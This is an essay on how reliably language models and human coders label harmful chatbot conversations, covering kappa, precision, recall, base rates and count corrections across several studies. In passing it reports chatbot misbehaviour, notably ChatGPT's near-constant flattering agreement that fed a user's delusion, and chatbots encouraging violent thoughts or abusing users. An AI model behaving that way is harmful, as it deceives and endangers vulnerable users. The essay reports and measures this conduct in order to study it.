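Their last test used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, they sampled 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with the one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The largest reported drop with the constitution was in GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements with Opus 4.6 over harassment, which fell by a factor of 57. The smallest was in Gemini's disagreements with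 Opus over hateful content, which fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

| Disagreements about intent, per 1,000 conversations | Hate speech | Harassment | Non-violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: three humans not unanimous | 23 | 43 | 301 |
| HarmBench: three models not unanimous | 14 | 38 | 84 |
| WildChat: GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6, paragraph | 2.9 | 22.9 | 7.2 |
| WildChat: GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6, constitution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

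The constitutions probably do make models more consistent, but some of these figures flatter the method.

The models' advantage over humans comes almost entirely from non-violent crime. For harassment, it amounts to about two conversations out of 392. For non-violent crime, the humans split on 118 conversations and the models on 33. Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 requests like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which the constitution covers but only one of the four coders flagged. If all of these split the three coders in the comparison, they account for about 100 of the 118 splits. Reminding the coders that piracy counts as a crime might have removed most of the gap.

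The human coders also seem to have had a harder task. Some of them filed conversations under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and didn't also apply non-violent crime. The models couldn't make this mistake because they assessed one category at a time.

The 57-fold fall may come partly from narrower categories, since disagreements per 1,000 conversations are not corrected for chance. If two models each flag 20 conversations in every 1,000 at random, they will disagree on about 39. If they each flag one in 1,000 at random, they will disagree on about two, a 20-fold fall even though they still agree no more than chance would predict. Many of the constitutions' rulings exclude content, such as fiction without a real target, hostility towards the chatbot and security questions with legitimate uses. Under the harassment constitution, models should also flag only when every required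 element is unambiguously present. Reporting kappa for both definitions would have helped to distinguish better agreement from fewer flags.

Small models benefited less. With the harassment constitution, GPT-5.4 Nano's intent labels still differed from Opus's in 5.9 conversations per 1,000. Nano often matched harmful keywords without applying the exclusions, which would be a problem for a company that wants a cheap flagger.

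None of the study's three categories covers self-harm, delusion or reliance, so it shows little about the hard conversation. Berlin and Swanda suggest that more contested categories might benefit more from constitutions, but they haven't tested this. Some samples had few positives, as few as 16 for harassment. Each model labelled each conversation only once per definition, though the same model can label a borderline case differently on another run. Cisco developed the method it was testing. It has not released the constitutions, because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, so outsiders can't check whether the rulings are sensible.

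### What agreement between models is worth

Berlin and Swanda describe the models' labels as both more accurate and more consistent, but judge many of those labels by whether they follow the constitution. If the constitution is wrong, following it closely makes the labels worse.

This happened with their first harassment constitution, which excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 26 of the 40 conversations that the human coders considered harassment. Of these, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human coders had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several models could have followed the constitution perfectly and agreed with each other about all 23, yet been wrong. A later version still missed about 19 of the 40.

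In this case the researchers changed the constitution to bring it closer to the coders. On film piracy, three of the four coders departed from the constitution, and the researchers decided that the coders were wrong. Both decisions seem reasonable, and Cisco can choose what its categories cover. But each required someone to judge what the category ought to mean, and the researchers could not have determined that by measuring consistency.

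Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. The ten models are therefore equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.1. Using more capable models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models.

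In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared toxicity labels from language models with those of human raters on news comments. All seven models were biased towards flagging comments with second-person words, so agreement between them would not have exposed the mistake. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". It did not show the bias on chatbot conversations, even though these are full of the word "you".

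Disagreement between models is more informative, because it can show where a definition is incomplete. Even with the constitutions, the three leading models in Berlin and Swanda's study produced 191 disagreements on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked some by hand and found most of them ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same constitution. Many involved role-play about real people, slurs in educational contexts or chatbots that abused their users. A person could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

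### Disagreement that no rule settles

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, coders apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, as in a survey.

One study compared labeling instructions by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

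| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than no definition. This result, from a different research team using human coders, supports Berlin and Swanda's view of short definitions. It also shows that people can follow detailed guidelines well, at least for one category at a time.

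A count of harm normally needs prescriptive labels, since readers have to know what standard the coders applied. Descriptive labels are better for measuring how much people's standards differ. If 8 out of 20 readers think the user in the hard conversation is in danger, their disagreement is a finding, not a fault in the coding. But when researchers give coders a short definition and take a majority vote, the coders fall back on their own opinions, and the result seems to follow a standard even though nobody wrote one down.

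Experts also disagree. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental health situations for OpenAI's October 2025 announcement agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they chose each label, which the announcement does not include. If they called half of the responses desirable, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is between (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42 and (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54. If they gave 80% of responses the same label, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is between 0.09 and 0.28.

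Such low values are plausible. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Low agreement among the clinicians matters less for OpenAI's comparison of its models, because a strict clinician and a lenient one could both see an improvement. The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

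In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated why clinicians disagree. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session, then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. Reliability was poor on every scale. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD, though the gap was modest.

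One scale measured how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help, and never gave a score below 3. Averaging their scores would give a figure that reflected neither psychiatrist's judgment. If a company counted responses that scored 2 or less, it would find at least 332 using the first psychiatrist's ratings and none using the second's.

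Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion could resolve these differences, because each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. This seems too pessimistic for some of the differences. A codebook could replace the disputed scale by asking separately whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers, and anyone using the counts could decide which mattered more. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives this approach some support. Its raters reached substantial agreement about responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that clinicians helped write. Those raters were not clinicians, though, which may have made it easier for them to set their own views aside.

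Other disagreements come from missing facts about the user. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study said that raters have to picture who is receiving a response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." In the hard conversation, one coder may picture a novelist and another someone who has stopped pretending. A codebook rule to assume the worst would make both coders agree, but they would know no more about the user.

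When coders disagree, researchers should keep each coder's label, because readers can't tell from the final rate alone how much of it depended on the person who settled the disputes. In *DisaBench*, two coders agreed on 382 items, of which they considered 17.5% harmful. A fifth rater settled the other 143, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The overall rate would have been 13% if that rater had called every disputed item safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

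A few coders don't represent the full range of opinion, even if their individual labels are kept. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing that range for each item would take dozens or even hundreds of people. A chatbot also has to either show a helpline or not, so someone must still choose a rule, but the rule can take disagreement into account. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree strongly about a case, the system should act more cautiously or send it to a person for review. A service could show a helpline just because experts disagree about a conversation, without counting the user as suicidal.

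### Merging categories that coders confuse

Merging categories is another way to end a dispute. *HarmPot* (2024) presents a codebook for judging whether social media posts in India could lead to violence. In the first test, three coders rated about 500 posts from 0 to 3 for their potential to cause harm, and chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. The researchers then merged some overlapping categories, for instance combining race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent". In the second test, agreement was 0.53.

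The mergers may have had little to do with the higher agreement. The researchers also added new categories and clarified their guidelines between the two tests, so it's impossible to tell from the figures which change helped. Merging race and nationality into "descent" spared coders a choice about whom a post mentions, but both figures measure agreement about how dangerous the post is. After discussing the remaining disagreements, the researchers decided that most were reasonable, stopped pushing for more agreement and planned to publish every coder's labels.

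Merging two categories can raise kappa without improving the taxonomy. In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) proved that when two coders use three or more categories, there is almost always one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. In one of his examples, both parents in 200 families chose one of three personality types for their oldest child, and the kappa between mothers and fathers was 0.49. Merging the second and third types raises it to 0.56, but merging the first and second lowers it to 0.31. A researcher who tries every merger will therefore almost always find one that raises kappa.

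Merging two categories raises kappa if coders confuse them often enough relative to chance. An increase can therefore show that coders find a boundary difficult, but not whether the boundary matters. Warrens warns that the merged scale may be more reliable but lack face validity.

Whether to merge two categories should depend on whether anyone needs the distinction. A company that responds to hate speech and harassment in the same way might lose little by counting both as abuse. Combining self-harm and emotional reliance into "psychological harm" would end disputes over which of the two labels applies, but the company could no longer tell from the count how many users might need a helpline. It is safer for coders to use the finer categories and for researchers to merge them only in the published totals, reporting kappa before and after merging. If coders used only the merged category, they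 would have to reread all its conversations to split it later.

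## Whether an automated flagger applies the categories as people do

Companies count harms across millions of conversations, more than people could read, so a model does nearly all the labelling. The fifth premise in the argument from flags to harm is that the model applies the categories as human coders do. Good agreement among the coders doesn't guarantee this. Moore and colleagues' coders almost always agreed about which chatbot messages facilitated violence, yet a majority rejected the model's label for seven of the ten messages it had flagged.

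### Testing a flagger against blind labels

To test a flagger, researchers set aside cases that were not used to write the codebook or the model's instructions. Coders label these cases without seeing the model's labels, which could sway them. Where the coders disagree, a majority vote or an adjudicator decides. For each category, the researchers then count the true positives (the model and the coders both apply the category), false positives (only the model does), false negatives (only the coders do) and true negatives (neither does). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

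To test their model, Gemini 3 Flash, Moore and colleagues drew 20 messages for each of their 28 codes, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten at random, for a total of 560. Three coders labelled each message from the same text and description that the model had received, without knowing the model's answer.

| | Coders' majority: yes | Coders' majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
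| Model: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

The model found 183 of the 191 true cases (96% recall), but only 183 of the 299 messages it flagged were true cases (61% precision). It left 253 of the 369 negative messages unflagged (69% specificity).

The model and the majority agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. By chance they would both say yes to 18.2% of messages (191/560 × 299/560) and both say no to 30.7% (369/560 × 261/560), for a total of 48.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.57, which Moore and colleagues report as 0.566.

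Kappa doesn't distinguish false flags from misses, so the value of 0.566 doesn't show that the model made 116 false flags and only eight misses. This imbalance matters to anyone counting harms, because in this sample the model's count would be 57% higher than the coders'.

Moore and colleagues describe the model's 0.566 as comparable to the coders' agreement with one another, a kappa of 0.613. This comparison makes the model look closer to the coders than it is, because the coders' figure compares individuals, whereas the model's compares it with a majority of three, which smooths out individual mistakes. A model as good as a typical coder should agree with the majority more often than two coders agree with each other. But the model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of messages, while pairs of coders agreed on 82.5% on average.

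*AROMA* (2026), a study of AI support for mental well-being, shows another way a model can be made to look better than people. Two coders labelled 100 segments of conversation and agreed with a kappa of 0.713. The model's kappa was 0.686 with one coder and 0.587 with the other, but 0.734 with the coders' consensus. The consensus figure covers only 79 segments, evidently the ones on which the coders agreed, so it leaves out the 21 that people found hardest.

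### The half chosen at random

Moore and colleagues also give separate results for the enriched half of their sample and the random half.

| | Chosen from the model's matches | Chosen at random | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the majority marked yes | 166 of 280 | 25 of 280 | 191 of 560 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| Precision | 66% | 39% | 61% |
| Recall | 99% | 76% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

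Accuracy is highest in the random half because most of its messages are easy. The model and the coders both left 225 of the 280 unflagged. A model that never flagged anything would have agreed with the coders on 255 of the 280, or 91%, compared with 87% for the real model. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is 77% in the random half and 49% in the whole sample, so kappa falls to 0.448 in the random half despite the high accuracy.

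The recall of 96% is high mostly because of how the researchers built the sample. Messages they chose because the model had flagged them could hardly count as misses. In the random half, the model missed 6 of 25 true cases, for a recall of 76%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 91%.

Precision fell to 39% because 30 of the 49 flags were false. Negative messages outnumbered true cases ten to one, so even a 12% error rate on the negatives produced more false flags than the 19 correct ones. Enriched samples usually hide this problem because they include too few negatives for the flagger to get wrong.

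That can't be the full explanation, however. Both halves contain flags from the same logs, and drawing more flags shouldn't change the share that are correct. The random half has more flags for common codes, but weighting each code's precision in the whole sample by how often the model used that code still gives about 62%. Chance probably doesn't account for the difference either, since the 95% interval for the random half is 25% to 54%. Perhaps the researchers drew the flagged messages in a way that favoured clear cases.

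The random half better represents the logs as a whole. In that half, the model gave 49 positive labels and the coders gave 25, so a count based on the model's labels would be about double one based on the coders'.

### Codes the model follows and codes it doesn't

The pooled figures cover codes of very different quality.

| Code | Kappa among coders | Kappa, model and majority | Flags the majority upheld |
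|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.86 | 0.80 | 8 of 10 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.88 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 0.38 | 0.25 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 4 of 13 |

The model did well on isolation, which people tend to state outright. It did badly on grand significance, where the coders also struggled. If its precision of 4/13 on that code held throughout the logs, the code would apply to about 12% of chatbot messages instead of the published 37.5%. With only 13 flags, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, even if the coders' majority was correct.

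The model's failure on facilitating violence is more worrying, because the coders had little trouble with that code. One of the paper's most alarming findings is that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases. (One passage says 17%, perhaps confusing this with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.) Two of the researchers checked all the users' messages in this analysis by hand, but not the chatbots' replies. The model may be more accurate about replies to violent messages than about chatbot messages in general. Still, if people upheld only three flags in ten, somebody should read those replies before anyone repeats the finding. The model flagged just 179 messages for this code in all the logs, and two people could read those in a day or so.

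The manual check shows how useful it is to read the flagged messages. In the test of 20 messages, the majority upheld eight of the model's ten flags for violent thoughts. When the two researchers read all 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts, they upheld only 82, or 62%. The test was too small to tell a good flagger from a mediocre one, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. For suicidal thoughts, the full check upheld 85% of the flags, close to the test's 80%.

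Some of the "false" flags are probably coders' mistakes. In one message the chatbot told the user, "I feel your feet on the Earth", and two of the three coders said that it had not misrepresented its abilities. The researchers later thought it probably had. They also suspected that the model was right about a summary that all three coders had rejected, and suggested that language models may be better than people at spotting summaries. A low kappa between model and coders is a reason to examine the disagreements, because the coders can be wrong.

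Over-flagging also occurs outside harm research. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a model to sort conversations into asking, doing and expressing, and checked 194 of them by hand. Overall agreement was substantial, but for "expressing" the model's precision was only 0.35, while its recall was 0.78. Counting the model's labels would therefore give more than twice the true number of "expressing" conversations.

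### Where to set the cut-off

Raising the score at which a message earns a label usually improves precision and lowers recall. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 messages express suicidal thoughts:

| Cut-off | Messages flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 19 | 32% | 95% |
| 7 | 30 | 16 | 53% | 80% |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 50% |

The same model flags 60, 30 or 12 cases in the same messages, depending on the cut-off. A cut-off somewhere between seven and nine might produce exactly 20 flags, but several would be wrong and the model would miss just as many true cases.

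If people will check every flag, the cut-off should be low, because checking can remove false flags but can't recover missed messages. Moore and colleagues chose a cut-off of nine for the codes about harm to maximise precision, then had two people read all 214 flags for suicidal and violent thoughts. Those readers would have removed the false flags anyway. A cut-off of seven would have given them more work but might have caught some users who wrote less explicitly.

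Nobody knows how many such users there were. The test found no missed messages for suicidal thoughts, a recall of 100%, but only ten of its 20 messages were chosen at random. The model flagged 81 of the almost 400,000 messages in the logs for this code, so ten random messages were very unlikely to include one it had missed.

Measuring recall for a rare harm takes a lot of reading. For example, a model might flag 100 of 100,000 messages, of which reviewers uphold 80. If the reviewers then read 1,000 random unflagged messages and find no true cases, up to 0.3% of the unflagged messages, or about 300, could still be true cases at the 95% confidence level. Recall could therefore be as low as 80/380, or 21%. Reviewers can estimate recall more precisely by sampling more heavily from unflagged messages with middling scores, where misses are most likely, and then weighting the results to match the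 logs.

Researchers should also fix the cut-off before they draw the test sample. Moore and colleagues seem to have raised it afterwards for a few codes. None of the 20 messages they tested for dismissing counterevidence reached the final cut-off of nine, although ten were supposed to be matches. The model and the majority both labelled all 20 as negative, so accuracy was 100%, while precision and recall were undefined. The model later applied this code to 6,145 messages, and the test does not show how many of those labels were right.

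### When the model shapes the answer key

Moore and colleagues revised their codebook where coders and the model disagreed, which helps to expose vague wording. If a model keeps labelling song lyrics about death as suicidal, for example, researchers can add lyrics to the exclusions. But they can't then use those lyrics to show that the model works, because they wrote the rule to fix its answers on them.

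Blind labels on a fresh sample largely solve this problem, but they don't show how the model would perform on other people's conversations. Moore and colleagues took their test messages from the same 19 users whose logs had inspired the codes. Setting aside a few users' complete logs at the start would have made a harder test. Blind labels also can't show whether the researchers dropped a distinction because the model couldn't apply it, since the coders use the revised codebook too. Some coders could label the test messages with an earlier version to check for this.

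The circularity is more serious when the model influences the labels themselves. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, tested 20 language models on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. They collected 43,851 snippets from screenshots on Reddit, screened them with six of the models, and kept conversations that at least four of the six had called unsafe. One annotator then gave each of 2,123 conversations one of nine labels: eight kinds of harm, or no harm. The kappa between these labels and the models' most common answer was 0.59.

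The annotator then reviewed the labels using the models' predictions as a reference, and the same 20 models were scored against the revised labels. Every label that the annotator changed to match the models' most common answer raised the scores of the models that had given that answer. Accuracy on the final labels ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. Those figures may still help rank models, but the 0.59 is better evidence of how well models agree with a person who hasn't seen their answers.

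The benchmark's annotator judged 465 conversations harmless, but models wrongly flagged from 3% to 90% of them, depending on the model. These rates would be lower in ordinary traffic, because at least four models had already misclassified each of these conversations. In one, the user and the chatbot acted out a story about escaping from a human sacrifice, and some models labelled it physical aggression.

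The models with the highest and lowest false-positive rates show why one statistic is not enough. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations, yet its precision for "no harm" was 100% because it was right about all 48 conversations it called harmless. Qwen3 4B had the lowest false-positive rate, 3%, but its overall accuracy was 53%. Manipulation was the hardest category. The best model's precision for it was 75% on conversations averaging seven messages, whereas people often manipulate one another over months.

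### Severity ratings that are nearly right

Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three measured the potential for disempowerment, and four measured conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, such as dependence on the chatbot. To validate the ratings, they compared 350 of them, from 50 conversations, with human ratings. They deliberately included many severe cases. The model's rating matched the human rating exactly about 75% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

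The second figure offers limited reassurance because coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. If the human ratings were spread evenly, random guesses would be within one level 62.5% of the time, and a model that called everything moderate would be within one level 75% of the time. The study's headline finding also concerns only the severe level. A model that rated every moderate conversation severe could inflate the severe count many times over and still always be within one level.

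Fifty conversations are also too few to show whether the severe count is right. The study found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. If the model wrongly gave this rating to one conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe ratings. Even a perfect score on 50 harmless conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but that figure depends on an error rate that nobody has measured precisely enough.

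Other errors would make the count too low. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations. In testing, it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any scale, and the rest never reached the main model.

The researchers also noticed a systematic mistake. The scale for authority projection is meant for users who treat the chatbot as an authority over them, such as by calling it "Master" or asking permission to sleep. The model also flagged some conversations with the roles reversed, which the researchers attributed to the classifier's limitations. An agreement rate can't reveal this kind of error, so someone has to read the flagged conversations, or at least a summary of them.

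### Tests on invented conversations

Real conversations about suicide are private and hard to find, so some researchers write their own. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tests ASTRA, a flagger consisting of instructions for GPT-5, on 100 conversations between a user and an AI therapist. Three clinicians wrote the conversations to illustrate eight categories of risky behaviour, such as a user with thoughts of self-harm or a therapist who flirts. About half of the risks were subtle. Two raters labelled the conversations and disagreed on 49 of the 800 labels, which a third rater settled.

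ASTRA identified all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm and wrongly flagged none of the other 79. It was less accurate about the therapist, missing 6 of the 23 conversations in which the therapist encouraged self-harm or failed to respond properly, and about a third of those in which the therapist was rude or repetitive. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across the categories. The weaker results make sense, because a model can find signs of self-harm in the user's words, but recognizing a poor response requires comparing it with what a good therapist would have said.

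Even when they try to be subtle, clinicians who write conversations to illustrate a category will probably produce clearer cases than real users do. Szoke warns that the findings don't show that ASTRA is ready for use with real people. The sample is also small, so even with no errors on 79 conversations, specificity could be as low as 95%. At that level, most flags for a harm that affects very few users would be false.

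In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH, a system that grades how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models played ten types of user in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus. With three other models in place of GPT-4o, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

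Bentley and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater. Alpha for the whole group was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone, which suggests that GPT-4o was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another. When GPT-4o rated the same conversations five times, alpha was 0.98, but this shows only that it repeats its own ratings, including the mistaken ones.

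The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 of the 450 ratings. The four models found between 77% and 85% of these. GPT-4o gave the rating 98 times, but it must have missed at least 16 of the clinicians' 106 and given the rating at least eight times when the clinicians did not. Its total is close to theirs because these errors offset each other, which might not happen with a different set of chatbots.

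All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and had trained together on its scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. Most of those users were at some risk of suicide. Bentley and colleagues want to test the system on data with more realistic rates of risk, where a judge would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

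### When very few users are at risk

The base rate is the true share of users or conversations in which a harm occurs. When it is low, even an accurate flagger can produce mostly false flags. Suppose OpenAI is right that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that a flagger has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

Among a million users, 1,500 would show these signs, and the flagger would find 1,350 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Its precision would be 1,350/11,335, or about 12%. The same flagger would have a precision of 99% on an enriched sample in which half of the users showed these signs.

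| Specificity | False flags per million users | Precision | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% | 1.13% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 57% | 0.23% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% | 0.14% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. That is reasonable for a system that offers people a helpline, but when OpenAI uses the system to count those people, it has to correct the total.

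### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The share of users who are flagged, f, is made up of true cases that the flagger finds and harmless cases that it flags by mistake. If p is the true share, then

f = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

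In the example, f is 1.1335%, so p = (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335/0.89 = 0.15%. The correction recovers the true figure exactly because the example uses the correct recall and specificity.

In practice, researchers have to estimate both recall and specificity, and a tiny error in specificity badly distorts the result. If they use a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate falls from 0.15% to about 0.04% (0.000335/0.889). At 99.1% it rises to 0.26%, and at 98.8% it is negative, which is impossible. Errors in recall matter much less, since using 80% instead of 90% only raises the estimate from 0.15% to 0.17%.

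Researchers would need to check about 38,000 harmless users to measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the estimate could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%. None of the validation studies above is nearly that large.

Reading a random sample of the flags is far more efficient. If reviewers read the conversations of 500 of the 11,335 flagged users and uphold 60 (12%), the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 9% to 15%. Multiplying that range by the number of flagged users and dividing by a recall of 90% gives an estimate of 0.12% to 0.19% of all users. This method doesn't require an estimate of specificity, but it still requires a good estimate of recall. The sampled flags must also come from the traffic being measured, because precision changes with the base rate.

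OpenAI doesn't say whether its 0.15% is a raw share of flagged users or a corrected estimate, and its announcement gives no precision or recall. If the figure is raw, the flagger's specificity must be at least 99.85%, since false flags can't outnumber all flags. That is much better than the 99% in the example, but the true share could still be far from 0.15%. With a specificity of 99.9% and a recall of 90%, it would be about 0.06%. With no false flags and a recall of 50%, it would be 0.30%. Among 900 million weekly users, the number NPR used, those shares amount to about 500,000 and 2.7 million people. Neither figure measures how many of those users came to harm.

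False flags also distort comparisons over time. If the share of users at risk halved from 0.15% to 0.075%, the share flagged in the example would fall only from 1.13% to 1.07%, because false flags stay at about 1% of users however few are at risk. A company would see a fall of 6% and might conclude that its new safeguards had barely worked. If the flagger instead overcounted by a constant factor, the share flagged would also halve.

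## Whether flags correspond to harm outside the conversation

The last premise in the argument from flags to harm is that a flag corresponds to something that happened to a person. Comparing a flagger with human coders can't establish this, because both read the same transcript. Suppose 100 users type the same sentence about not being around next year, and 30 of them are thinking about suicide. If the coders and the flagger label all 100 as suicidal, they will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong about 70 users. A longer codebook wouldn't help, since nothing in the sentence distinguishes the 30 users from the other 70.

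Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose speech is disorganised may pose no danger to themselves. Testing whether flags correspond to harm outside the conversation therefore requires outside evidence, such as an interview, a questionnaire or a hospital record.

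### Five kinds of outside evidence

The table applies five kinds of validity to a flagger for emotional reliance.

| Validity | What researchers test | Result that supports the category | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Whether flags agree with another measure of the same harm | Flagged users score higher on an established questionnaire about dependence | Flagged and unflagged users score alike |
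| Discriminant | Whether flags differ from measures of other things | Flags track dependence more closely than they track loneliness or hours of use | Flags track loneliness or hours of use more closely |
| Known-groups | Whether flags separate groups that already differ in the harm | People in treatment for compulsive chatbot use get far more flags than equally heavy users without problems | Both groups get flags at similar rates |
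| Predictive | Whether flags precede later events | Flagged users see less of their friends six months later, allowing for how often they saw them before | Flagged users fare the same as similar unflagged users |
| Consequential | What happens when someone acts on the flags | Users who see a prompt after a flag get more support from other people | Users hide their feelings or move to a chatbot with no safeguards |

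If flags fail a convergent test against questionnaire answers, the questionnaire may be at fault rather than the flagger. Questionnaires are especially weak at detecting delusions, because people with a delusion believe it and won't report it as one.

Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect, but the other results can mislead without it. Suppose a flagger flags 1% of conversations at random. A user with 10 conversations a month has a 10% chance of at least one flag, and a user with 200 has an 87% chance. If heavy users are also more dependent on the chatbot, flagged users will score higher for dependence, and the flagger will seem to have convergent validity. Comparing users with similar amounts of use would show that its flags are unrelated to dependence.

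### A million words from one user

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him (Nolan, 2025). He broke free of the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and wrote about them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

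Adler ran classifiers on the transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, using ones that OpenAI had published earlier that year as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. This was in effect a known-groups test with a sample of one person.

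This result would be expected if the classifiers detect conversations that harm people, but also if ChatGPT agreed with everybody that spring. Landymore gives no figures for other users, and 85% means little without them. If the rate in other very long conversations were 5%, the classifier would look excellent, but if it were 80%, the classifier would be nearly useless for finding people like Brooks. Moore and colleagues' 19 logs also lack a comparison group, since all the users reported harm. In addition, correctly flagging the only case tested is compatible with a recall anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

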